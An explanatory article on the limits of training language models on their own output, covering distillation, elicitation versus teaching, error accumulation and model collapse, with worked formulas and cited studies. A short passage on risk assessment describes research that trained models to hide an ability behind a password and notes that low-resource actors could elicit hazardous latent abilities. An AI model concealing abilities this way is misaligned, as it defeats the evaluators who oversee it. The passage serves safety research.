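# The limits of self-generated training data: error accumulation, model collapse and what a model can teach itself

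## What is self-generated training data, and what limits are claimed for it?

Self-generated training data is text that a language model writes and developers then use to train the same model or a later version of it. It is one kind of synthetic data, which comes from a model or an automated pipeline instead of from people or measurement. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, call data synthetic based only on its origin, regardless of whether it is accurate, so a correct proof from a theorem-proving program counts as synthetic.

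The practice has grown because human text is running short. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues reproduce a projection that the largest training sets will probably have used up the public stock around 2028. Much of that stock is also of little use. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filters can throw out as much as 90% of raw web text. Developers fill the gap with synthetic text. The company Arcee trained the largest of its Trinity models on 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that the data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity models' training data.

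### How a language model learns

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. Training starts from random parameters. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and keep adjusting the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, they maximise

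Σᵢ log P(token i | the tokens before it)

summed over the whole text. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers. But the formula contains no term for truth. A false sentence in the training text pulls on the parameters in the same way as a true one.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers correct this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions paired with good answers. Van Duijn and colleagues estimate that pretraining a large commercial model can take months, while fine-tuning typically takes minutes to hours. Fine-tuning is therefore affordable for many people who could not pay to build a model.

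### Generate, check, train

Synthetic data takes three steps to make and use. A model called the generator receives instructions and usually some seed material, and writes many examples. A verifier, which may be a person, a program, an experiment or another model, then accepts, rejects or scores them. Finally, the student, the model being trained, learns from the examples that pass.

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project to build open models for Portuguese, generated training data by giving existing datasets as seeds to three sizes of Qwen2.5. The largest model wrote the difficult material, such as worked mathematical reasoning, and the smallest wrote structured summaries of low-quality web pages. The team then removed texts that overlapped with known test sets and texts with non-Latin characters, but neither filter checks whether a text is true.

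Checks differ a great deal in what they establish. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues describes making training data for an assistant that can look up forecasts. One model writes a request, asking what the weather will be in Leiden this weekend and whether to bring an umbrella. Another model calls a forecasting tool, receives a simulated reply (rain on Saturday, clear on Sunday) and writes advice to match. The verifier confirms that the call was well formed and that the advice agrees with the reply, but nothing compares the reply with the actual weather in Leiden. The process therefore does not use ground truth, meaning the correct answer as fixed by the world or a set of formal rules, regardless of any model's output. This does no harm when teaching a model to use tools, but the data would be useless for teaching it meteorology.

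An external signal is information about the task that enters training from outside the model, such as a compiler's output, an instrument's measurement or a page of human writing. Li and colleagues also count the verdicts of a judge model, provided the judge stays fixed while the student model changes. If the judge changes along with the student, its verdicts come to depend on the student's state and are no longer external.

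### Four practices that share a name

"Training on AI output" can mean four different things, and they differ in where the student's new information comes from.

In the simplest form, a model writes text and developers train the same model on it. This is a closed loop unless developers check the text or add new material. STaR, a method from 2022, adds a check. A model writes out its reasoning for each of a set of problems, and developers fine-tune it only on the reasoning that reached the correct answer, according to an answer key the model did not write.

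Distillation trains a student model on the output of another, usually stronger, model called the teacher. Developers who can see the teacher's probabilities train the student to match them token by token, so it also learns how probable the alternatives to each token were. Customers of a commercial model generally see only its text and fine-tune on that, though most providers' terms forbid using it to build a competitor. Either way, the student can gain knowledge from the teacher that it lacked, without anyone writing it down for the purpose. Successful distillation is therefore poor evidence about what a model can do with its own output alone.

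A model can also rewrite human documents. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes this from "textbook-style" data, which a model composes without a source page. Rewriting accounts for most of the Trinity figure, about 6.5 trillion of the 8 trillion tokens. In rewriting, the facts seem to come from the page and only the arrangement from the model. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used models of different sizes to turn web pages into mathematical problems with solutions, mixed the results half and half with ordinary web text, and trained a new student model on each mixture. The student's average benchmark score was 13.80 when the rewriter had 270 million parameters, 15.31 at 1 billion and 14.76 at 27 billion. If the rewriter's own knowledge were the main source of improvement, the largest rewriter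 should have produced clearly the best student. *BeyondWeb* (2025) similarly reports only marginal gains from rewriters above 3 billion parameters. However, the students in the Niklaus experiments were small, and one rewriting prompt, which was more elaborate, did benefit from a 4-billion-parameter model.

Reinforcement learning against a checker doesn't require example solutions to imitate. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker such as a software test scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable. Filtered fine-tuning, as in STaR, uses the checker only to choose which samples to train on. Reinforcement learning uses the scores in the parameter update itself, so the model also learns from failed attempts. The attempts are all literally self-generated data, but the scores come from outside the model.

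Real projects mix these sources. The Korean-focused model A.X K2 learned partly from synthetic text from stronger open models and partly from text produced by its developer's own models, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The phrase "trained on synthetic data" therefore doesn't identify which models produced the data.

### Three claims about limits

Sceptics of the practice make three claims:

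- Errors accumulate: mistakes in generated text pass into the student, whose own output hands them on with new ones added.
- Repetition causes collapse: when each generation of models trains on the output of the last, the rare cases (the tail of the distribution) disappear first and general quality follows.
- The generator and the verifier set a ceiling: a student cannot know more than the two of them supply.

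None of these limits entails the others, though people often confuse them. Suppose a model writes only true sentences about birds, but writes about sparrows and pigeons more often than its training text did. After enough rounds, its successors may stop writing about hoopoes altogether, even though no false sentence ever entered the data. Now suppose the model keeps every species in proportion but gets a few more wingspans wrong each round. Errors then accumulate while the variety stays intact.

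A loop can have a ceiling without either kind of decay. If it copied itself perfectly, it would run forever without loss but would never produce a fact about a bird missing from its original data. This is the best case for a closed loop in the information-theoretic argument of Li and colleagues. Decay can also occur without a ceiling, since a good checker may let new correct answers about one subject into training while everything it does not check gets worse. An experiment in which a model degrades over many rounds therefore does not show how much it could have gained from one.

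### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

The ceiling claim depends on the distinction between elicitation, which brings out an ability a model already has, and teaching, which gives it one it lacks. Suppose a model's pretraining text included a great deal of Portuguese, but its fine-tuning examples were all in English, so it answers in English. A handful of examples, or perhaps just a request, will switch it to Portuguese, because the grammar and vocabulary are already in its parameters. A second model that was never trained on any Portuguese would have to learn the nouns, verb endings and idioms, which a request can't supply. Donoway, Joren and colleagues point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) that a latent ability and an absent one can give identical results on a first test.

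They also give a simple account of why elicitation is cheap. The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct replies, among them "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model capable of all three may need a single example to settle which sort of reply the task calls for. Teaching a subject with many separate parts is another matter. If a learner has to meet each of n concepts at least once, and examples arrive at random, the expected number of examples is

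n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

or roughly n log n. For a vocabulary of 1,000 words that comes to about 7,500 examples before the last word turns up. Real words are not equally common, so the true number would be higher.

To measure the difference, Donoway and colleagues propose a quantity called excess description length. Developers feed the model its training examples in order, note how badly it predicts each answer just before learning from it, and subtract the finished model's average loss on fresh examples:

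EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on unseen examples)

The result, in bits, includes only information that carries over to new cases. Random labels, which a model can memorise but not generalise from, score about zero. This argument is theoretical and illustrated with toy models, but measurements on real models are consistent with it. *Bits That Count* applies the same quantity to several model families and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

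The line between eliciting a capability and teaching one is not sharp. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on what a model can practically produce within a given budget of samples and computation, which they call its accessible support. Training that makes behaviour within this support more frequent is elicitation, and training that adds new behaviour to it is "capability creation", their term for teaching. An answer that turns up once in ten thousand tries therefore counts as accessible for a laboratory that can pay for that many tries, but not for a hobbyist who can't.

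The training method alone does not show whether a model has learned something new or only amplified what it could already do. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may teach something, while reinforcement learning may only amplify. In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for straying from the original model. The ideal result of such training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(R/β), up to a common factor, where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1 and a reward advantage of 1, a response that was a thousand times rarer than its rival becomes about 22 times more common than it. Benchmark scores would rise sharply, even though the original model could already produce that response.

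### Why risk assessors ask

Whether an ability is latent or must be taught matters to people who assess the dangers of AI models, because it affects who could give a model a hazardous ability and what resources they would need. If the ability is latent, Donoway and colleagues note, actors with few resources may be able to bring it out with little data and computing power. If someone has to teach it, the barrier is higher and easier to predict. A poor result on a first test does not prove that a model lacks an ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) cite numerous cases in which people drew unsuspected abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. The researchers trained models to hide an ability behind a password to learn which elicitation techniques would uncover it.

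The question is most pressing for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and fine-tune, and several groups have directly tested what hazardous fine-tuning of these models achieves. Synthetic data matters because it appears to remove the need for the most expensive ingredient, a large body of examples written by experts. If a model could generate its own training data on a subject it does not know, almost the only remaining barrier would be the price of computing time. If the ceiling claim is right, the missing knowledge must still come through the generator or the verifier, and an adversary without experts or a laboratory would have to find a source for it.

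## Why do errors build up when a model trains on its own output?

In the claim that errors accumulate, an error is any departure from the original data. A model that writes about pigeons more often than the original data does is therefore in error, even if every sentence about them is true.

### Three sources of error

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) traces the build-up of errors to finite samples, the model's limited expressiveness and imperfect training.

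They treat finite samples as the main source of error. A student model trains on only a limited number of the examples its generator could write, and by chance some things appear too often in them and others not at all. This error would vanish if the number of examples were infinite.

Limited expressiveness means that the model can't represent the data, however much of it there is. Suppose the data form two equal, well-separated clusters and the model can only fit a single bell curve. The best fit puts the peak in the gap between the clusters, where there are hardly any data. On its own, this error happens only once, because the next model is trained on data with a single hump, which a single bell curve can reproduce exactly.

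Errors from imperfect training would remain even with unlimited data and a fully flexible model. The usual training method adjusts the parameters in small steps and favours some solutions over others for reasons unrelated to the data, so it may miss the best fit.

The three sources of error interact, and a more expressive model does not always help. It may come closer to the true distribution, but it may also copy random quirks in its training sample more faithfully and pass them on to models trained on its output.

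The settings that developers use to generate text can add further distortion. A low "temperature" makes likely tokens even more likely, and top-p and top-k sampling discard unlikely ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that strict settings remove rare cases from the generated text, which then becomes the next training set. These settings always make rare cases less common, whereas sampling noise can also make them more common.

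### A bell curve refitted a hundred times

A small example without any neural network isolates the effect of finite samples. Take n numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and compute their mean and their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. Now draw n new numbers from the fitted curve, throw the old ones away, fit again, and repeat. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write each round as

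new mean = old mean + a random step with variance (old variance ÷ n)

new variance = old variance × χ² ÷ (n − 1)

Here χ² is a random number drawn from a chi-squared distribution with mean n − 1. Each round therefore multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1.

With n = 100, that multiplier typically differs from 1 by about 14%, in either direction. Repeated multiplication shrinks the typical result, because a 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 of the starting variance, a loss of about 2% over two rounds, or 1% per round. After 100 rounds, the typical (median) variance is about 36% of the original. The average over many runs stays at 100% only because a few runs have a much larger variance. Roughly one run in six finishes above 150% of the original, and one in six below 9%. If the process continues, the variance goes to zero in practically every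 run. Once the points lie close together, the next fit has only a narrow cluster to work from, which contains no information about how wide the original was.

Meanwhile the mean moves in a random direction each round, by about a tenth of the current standard deviation. The steps partly cancel, but their expected squares add up to 100 × 1/100 = 1 over 100 rounds, so the mean ends up about one original standard deviation from where it began.

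The shrinking and the wandering can each happen without the other. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) analyses them separately. If the modeller knows the variance and re-estimates only the mean, the expected squared error of the mean grows by 1/n every round, without limit, while the curve keeps its width. If the modeller knows the mean and re-estimates only the variance, the curve stays centred and narrows to a spike.

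It is easy to run the two together. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in this kind of loop the variance goes to zero and the expected distance from the original data grows without limit, which sounds as if the shrinkage caused the growing distance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, show that it does not. For two normal curves in one dimension, the squared distance in the theorem is

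(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

A curve whose width shrinks to zero adds at most the square of the original standard deviation to this sum. The drift of the mean adds the part that grows without limit, but only as an average over many runs. Suresh and colleagues show that in any single run the mean's steps shrink along with the variance, so the mean eventually settles at a finite but wrong value.

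The theorem also assumes that each model trains only on the previous model's output. The original article misprinted the symbols for this condition, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) fixed them in an *Author Correction*.

After k rounds with n points each, the typical variance is roughly exp(−k/n) of the original. With a million points per round instead of a hundred, the variance would take about a million rounds to fall to 36%. Suresh and colleagues conclude that simple models forget slowly when the samples are large and the fitting is close to optimal.

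Errors build up faster when the fitting is biased, as Xu and colleagues prove for a broad class of models. For example, dividing by n instead of n − 1 when computing the variance lowers each estimate by only 1% at n = 100, but the reduction repeats every round, and after 100 rounds the typical variance is about 13% of the original instead of 36%. Imperfect training and low-temperature sampling can both act as biases of this kind, so the slow rates in the toy model are probably close to a best case. Larger samples reduce the buildup. If the modeller starts with n samples and doubles the number every round, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds 2/n, but the amount of data to generate and train on grows exponentially.

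### How a rare item disappears

Suppose an item makes up one in a thousand of the original data, and each generation trains on 1,000 samples from the one before. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the chance that an item with frequency p is missing from M samples as

(1 − p)^M

which here is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. There is another 37% chance that the item turns up exactly once, and a 26% chance that it turns up at least twice, in which case the next model takes it to be at least twice as common as it really was. Averaged over many runs, the item's frequency doesn't change at all. But zero is a trap. A model that estimates probabilities by counting gives an unseen item a probability of zero and never produces it, so later generations can't recover it by resampling.

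The losses therefore add up, and the chance that the item has gone rises from 53% after two rounds to 84% after ten. In the runs where it survives ten rounds, it is on average about six times as common as it was at the start, which is just as much of an error. Biologists call this process genetic drift, in which a small population loses rare gene variants by chance. Shumailov and colleagues follow the process until only one item is left, and the chance that any given item is the one left equals its original frequency.

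Common items are much more likely to survive. Suresh and colleagues prove that an item that occurs λ times in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least about 1 − exp(−λ/k). An item that occurs 1,000 times has a better than 99.99% chance of lasting 100 rounds, compared with about 2% for an item that occurs once.

The same arithmetic applies to a rare fact and a rare mistake. Plain resampling will wipe out some statements and make others more common, regardless of whether they are true.

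In text, distinctive phrases tend to disappear before the individual words in them do. Riis trained an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. When a sequence of words drops out of the training text, such a model has to predict the next word from fewer preceding words, so its output is still fairly fluent but more generic.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested the drift account on word-trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each generation trained on 30,000 tokens generated by the previous one. After twelve generations, about four in five of the rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) had vanished from the training text, and the Darwin model was producing text like "struggle of the on that may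 inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." Le compared the losses with a simulation that only resampled words at their current frequencies, with no fitted parameters. The simulation predicted the surviving share of rare words to within 0.03 at every generation, including in runs that mixed in some human text. For models this simple, finite sampling seems to account for practically all of the loss of rare words.

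### The OPT-125M experiment

Neural language models are harder to analyse, because they don't simply count. The usual way to track their decline is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a piece of real text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token | the tokens before it))

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts the next token as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

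In the best-known experiment, from the same 2024 article, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write a 64-token continuation of each block. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation of the model. They ran the whole chain five times.

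When later rounds of training used no original text, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. Elsewhere the article gives 34 as the average for the first fine-tuned model, so the starting level is uncertain, even though perplexity did rise. When each round kept a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor.

Later generations produced more passages that the first model rated as highly probable, so the output was narrowing. They also produced a growing minority of passages that the first model would almost never have produced, which means that new errors were coming in too. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with churches, the fifth generation with a long list of languages, and the ninth with jackrabbits whose tails came in a series of colours. Because the later text was so repetitive, the researchers penalised repetition during generation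 to check whether it was the cause. This made things worse, roughly doubling perplexity compared with the original.

Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the same results differently. They note that in the published figure, perplexity rises at first, then falls somewhat and levels off roughly 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. On this interpretation, errors did build up, but they stopped compounding within a few generations. Whether this counts as collapse depends on which of several competing definitions one uses.

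The decline may have levelled off because every synthetic passage continued a real Wikipedia block, so human text still influenced each generation. Le repeated the experiment without such prompts and sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, whereas the original used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. Over ten generations Le's perplexity rose from 47 to 102, a much steeper relative rise than in the original, and 59% of the rare words survived. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to attribute the steeper rise entirely to the lack of prompts.

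The 59% is well above the 33% predicted by the drift calculation, which worked well for trigram models. Le suggests this is because every generation started afresh from OPT's pretrained parameters, which hold vocabulary from a large body of human text that never passed through the loop. Consistent with this, when Le trained a small character-level model from scratch in each generation, only 4% of the rare words were left after six generations. Most of that loss came at the first copy because the model misspelled rare words, so poor copying added to the loss from sampling.

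The OPT-125M experiment showed that the mechanism operates in a neural language model, but it provides little evidence of how fast a current model would degrade. The model was tiny even by the standards of 2024, and the experiment replaced all of the training data every round, which developers don't do when they build large models.

### Predicting how fast the damage spreads

Some work from 2026 tries to quantify how fast errors build up, and much of it uses diffusion models. These generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, the model uses a learned estimate, called the score, of which direction leads towards more probable images.

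Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, derive upper and lower bounds on how far an error in the score shifts a model's output in a single round. They then follow the shift through many rounds, with a fraction α of fresh real data in each. Up to constant factors and a fixed offset, the accumulated distance from the real data is

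Σ (1 − α)^(2m) × (squared score error made m rounds ago)

plus a similarly fading remainder from the starting point. Mixing in fresh data shrinks the difference between the model's distribution and the real one by a factor of 1 − α, and the distance measure squares that difference, hence the 2 in the exponent. With 10% fresh data, an error from ten rounds ago still counts for 12% of its original weight. With 50%, it counts for less than a millionth. As α approaches zero the discount disappears, and old errors simply add to new ones.

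The formula holds only if the errors are small and shrink quickly enough from round to round for their sum to stay finite. Khelifa and colleagues show that the distance can't settle at zero if every round adds at least a fixed amount of detectable error. Fresh data removes the effect of earlier errors, but it doesn't prevent new ones in the next round of training.

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, ask whether one can forecast the loss of a rare group without running the whole chain many times. They train many models for one generation each, on datasets with different numbers of rare examples, and record how much of the rare group each model reproduces. They then combine these results, round by round, with the exact probabilities of drawing each number of rare examples. This lets them forecast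 the chance that, after six rounds, the core of the rare group (its most characteristic examples) has fallen below half its proper share.

For a diffusion model on simple two-dimensional data, the forecasts missed the observed failure rates by 2.6 percentage points on average across 42 settings. For nine of the ten kinds of model tested, the forecasts came within 5.7 points. The exception was a standard version of DDIM, a diffusion method with no randomness in its sampling steps, where they were off by 16.4 points. Forecasting six generations from one works only if the model keeps making the same sort of error, and DDIM's outliers accumulated until they made up 47% of its output on the rare side by the sixth generation.

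Their image experiment shows how the loss of rare cases can go unnoticed if one only counts the images in each category. The data were small pictures of T-shirts and bags, 20% of them bags. Each round used 128 training images, including 72 new real ones, and the researchers deliberately added noise to the synthetic ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, so the count showed no loss. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share, compared with 82% without added noise. The noise had distorted some T-shirts enough for them to be classified as bags, and had made the typical bags less typical.

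All these calculations assume that the right answer stays the same while the models copy it. Le drops that assumption and describes the share of facts that a line of models gets right as

next share = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × current share

where φ is the chance that fresh data supply a fact, σ is the chance that copying preserves it, and u is the chance that the fact has changed in the meantime. With no fresh data and perfect copying, a 5% rate of change leaves only about 60% of the answers correct after ten rounds. Le tested this on a made-up world of 2,000 facts. After calibration on a version in which nothing changed, the formula and a companion one for outdated answers predicted the results for mid- and low-frequency facts in the changing version to within 0.03 on average. Models that inherited their predecessor's parameters kept more facts when the world stood still, and gave more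 outdated answers when it didn't.

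## When does repeated training on model output lead to collapse?

Researchers disagree about when collapse happens partly because they use the word for different things. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, with some papers moving between several of them. The definitions fall into three families:

- Loss on real data gets worse. Some researchers require a sharp rise (often without saying how sharp), some count any rise at all, and some count only a rise that continues without limit.
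- The output changes shape. Its variety shrinks towards zero, whole groups of real cases vanish or blur together, rare cases vanish, or the models start to produce things that never occur in the real data.
- Extra training data stops helping as much as it normally would.

The same chain of models can collapse under one definition but not under another. Schaeffer and colleagues hold that the OPT-125M chain collapsed in the sense that it produced invented output, but not in the sense that its loss grew without limit.

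Two teams have even drawn opposite conclusions from a single figure. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on photographs of faces, adding synthetic faces to the real ones each round. The standard measure of the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. Alemohammad's team called this collapse, since for them any increase counted. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, took the same curve as evidence that collapse had been avoidable all along, since for them only an endless increase counted. Both readings are correct on their own terms. A doubled error matters a great deal to someone choosing training data, but it is a long way from the useless models of the popular accounts. (Schaeffer is an author of both the survey of definitions and the more optimistic reading,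 so the survey does not come from a neutral party.)

### Replacing old data or keeping it

The most important difference between the experiments is whether they keep the old data. In many early experiments, including the bell-curve example and the main OPT-125M run, each generation trained only on the previous generation's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared this with training each generation on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

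In one experiment, researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of very simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset as large as the original. In one version, the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other, they were added to the old ones. With replacement, loss on held-out original stories rose with each round for every model size and both sampling temperatures, and it rose faster at the lower temperature. By the eighth round, a 125-million-parameter model was producing nonsense such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the data accumulated instead, the loss stayed level or fell slightly.

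GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so "real" data in this experiment means any data from outside the loop, whether it came from a person or a model.

The results for other kinds of data were slightly more mixed. For a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, accumulation kept the loss roughly constant over eight rounds. With replacement, most of the deterioration came in the first synthetic round. For a variational autoencoder, an older and simpler kind of image generator, replacement ended with every face looking the same. Accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but rarer details such as glasses and accessories disappeared, even though the training set kept all the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, with a different architecture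 and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation. They could not explain the discrepancy.

Linear regression makes it possible to calculate why the old data matter so much. Each example consists of d input numbers and an answer, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The modeller estimates the weights from T examples. The fitted model then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the modeller fits again. After n rounds the expected error, meaning the squared distance between the estimated answers and the true ones before noise, is

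with replacement: e × n

with accumulation: e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

where e = σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) is the error of the first model, which saw only real data.

With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, e is 0.1. Under replacement, each round adds the full 0.1, so the error reaches 2.0 after 20 rounds. Under accumulation, the error is about 0.16 after 20 rounds and can never exceed 0.1 × π²/6, or about 0.164. This is because the newest answers make up only 1/i of the data in round i, so their noise moves the fit only 1/i as far and adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The sum of 1/i² stays below π²/6 for any number of rounds.

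Training on more data accounts for only part of accumulation's advantage. Suppose each round discards the old data but generates as many new examples as accumulation would have gathered by then. The terms then shrink as 1/i, which gives an error of about 0.36 after 20 rounds. That is much lower than 2.0, but the error keeps growing very slowly because the sum of 1/i has no upper limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same check on their language models and found that they still declined, but more slowly.

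Even in the favourable case, the error settles 64% above where it started. Whether accumulation prevents collapse therefore depends on whether collapse means any rise in loss or only unlimited growth. Accumulation also takes more computation, since the twentieth model trains on 20 times as much data as the first, and only 5% of that data is original.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that accumulation is nevertheless much closer to what developers do. Developers' datasets have kept growing. Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The accumulation experiments are harsher than real training in two ways, because they add no new human data and don't filter the synthetic text.

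### A small share of bad data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion, that as little as 1% of synthetic data can be enough for collapse. They mean collapse in the sense that additional data stops helping. Their calculation also uses linear regression, but with no repeated rounds. The modeller trains once, on a mixture of real examples and synthetic ones whose answers follow a slightly wrong rule. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately

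noise × (d ÷ n) + (synthetic share)² × mismatch

Here n is the total number of examples, and the mismatch measures how far the wrong rule's answers are from the right ones. More data shrinks the noise term towards zero but doesn't change the other term as long as the synthetic share stays the same. The error therefore has a floor, and the only way to remove it is to cut the synthetic share to zero or improve the synthetic data.

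If the noise and the mismatch are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% puts the floor at 0.0001, and the noise term falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per input. At a share of 10%, the floor is 0.01, which the noise term reaches at 100 examples per input. So the claim about 1% is true, but in this calculation the loss is very small and would be noticeable only with an enormous dataset. The ratio doesn't carry over to a language model in any straightforward way.

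The result is also compatible with the one about accumulation, because the two assume different kinds of mistake. In the accumulating loop, the generator learned from real data, and its mistakes are random noise that would shrink with more data. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a generator whose mistakes stay the same size regardless of how much data there is. A language model probably makes both kinds of mistake, since more data reduces its sampling errors but not systematic habits such as a preference for stock phrases.

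Giving synthetic examples less weight does not prevent collapse when they are mixed with real data. Dohmatob and colleagues calculate that, with plenty of real data, the best weight for synthetic examples is close to zero, which amounts to discarding them.

Their experiments partly support the theory. Small networks that recognise handwritten digits stopped improving when a fixed share of their training labels came from another network. The language experiments used GPT-2 models and BabiStories, a remake of TinyStories written by the open model Mixtral. With a moderate share of second-hand stories in the training data, the models improved more slowly as the number of training tokens grew. The team expects the improvement to stop eventually, but this is an extrapolation.

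They also found that larger models can do worse. Of three models trained only on synthetic stories, the largest (204 million parameters) did best up to about 10 billion tokens, but beyond about 30 billion the smaller ones had lower loss. The theory predicts this kind of reversal, because a larger model with enough data reproduces the faults of its source more exactly.

### When keeping the old data still fails

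Regression is also a special case because the fitted model generates only the answers, while the inputs come from the real data. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study a wide range of models that generate whole examples. They always fit these models by choosing the parameters that make the accumulated data most probable, the same principle used in language-model pretraining.

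Their main theorem is good news for accumulation. If the model family is smooth enough, the distance between the fitted and the true parameters stays below

constant × √(log(4d/δ) ÷ n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the number of parameters and n the number of examples that each round adds. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound. It matters only in that n has to grow with it, and a power of its logarithm is enough. A long chain therefore remains accurate even as the share of real data approaches zero. The proof relies on the same dilution as in regression, and the same π²/6 turns up in it.

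Smoothness means, roughly, that a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in what the model generates. Barzilai and Shamir give an example of how training can fail without it. Suppose the real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model family can represent this exactly, but it can also place a little probability between 2 and 3, part of it in a spike whose width shrinks extremely fast as its share of the probability grows. The first model, fitted to n real numbers, is almost perfect, but it places a probability of the order of 1/n between 2 and 3. When it generates n new numbers, there is a fixed chance, however large n is, that at least one lands in that range. The second model then puts a spike on that number, because a sufficiently narrow spike makes the number so probable that this outweighs the worse fit to all the others. The second model is therefore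 badly wrong, even though the training set still contains all the real data.

In that construction, the model family depends on n. A more elaborate second construction removes this dependence. The number of rounds before collapse then grows with n, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly, for example as log log n.

Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge that these families are artificial, and they doubt that a counterexample could work without such abrupt jumps. They also think that neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately, since a network gives every possible output some probability and common training techniques keep its parameters from growing too large. This is their judgement, and they have not proved it for language models. The counterexamples do show that keeping the real data is not enough to guarantee against collapse, because one stray synthetic example can ruin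 a model that is sensitive enough to it.

### How little outside data is enough?

A loop that adds new outside data every round should be safer than one that only keeps its original data. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) find that the amount needed to prevent collapse can be very small. *Physical Review Letters* published an expanded version in May 2026, with Di Sarra as a fourth author. The work covers exponential families, which are distributions that a fixed set of averages describes completely. Examples include the bell curve and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as calls to a switchboard in an hour.

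In the simplest case, the model is an estimate of a coin's bias. In each round, the modeller simulates M flips using the current estimate and re-estimates the bias from the results. The estimate drifts at random until it reaches 0% or 100% heads, where it stays. The model has then collapsed, in the sense that its output no longer varies. Jangjoo and colleagues also show that models with more parameters tend to lose variety faster.

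Jangjoo and colleagues prove that the estimate no longer collapses if every round adds one example from outside the loop to the M self-generated ones, however large M is. A coin stuck on heads comes unstuck as soon as an outside tail arrives. With a million self-generated examples, the outside example pulls on the estimate only about one millionth as strongly as it would alone. But the random drift weakens at the same rate as M grows, so the balance between the two doesn't change.

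A model can avoid collapse in this sense and still be inaccurate. According to their formula, a model that receives m outside examples per round ends up about as uncertain as one fitted to just 2m real examples. Take a Poisson distribution with a true average of 8 and one outside example per round. In the long run, the model's average varies around 8 with a standard deviation of 2, the same as the average of two real counts. With 50 outside examples per round, the standard deviation falls to about 0.3. One outside example per round is therefore enough to prevent collapse, but a good model needs many more. As with the bell curve, though, large samples make the decline so slow that no developer would run the loop long enough to see it.

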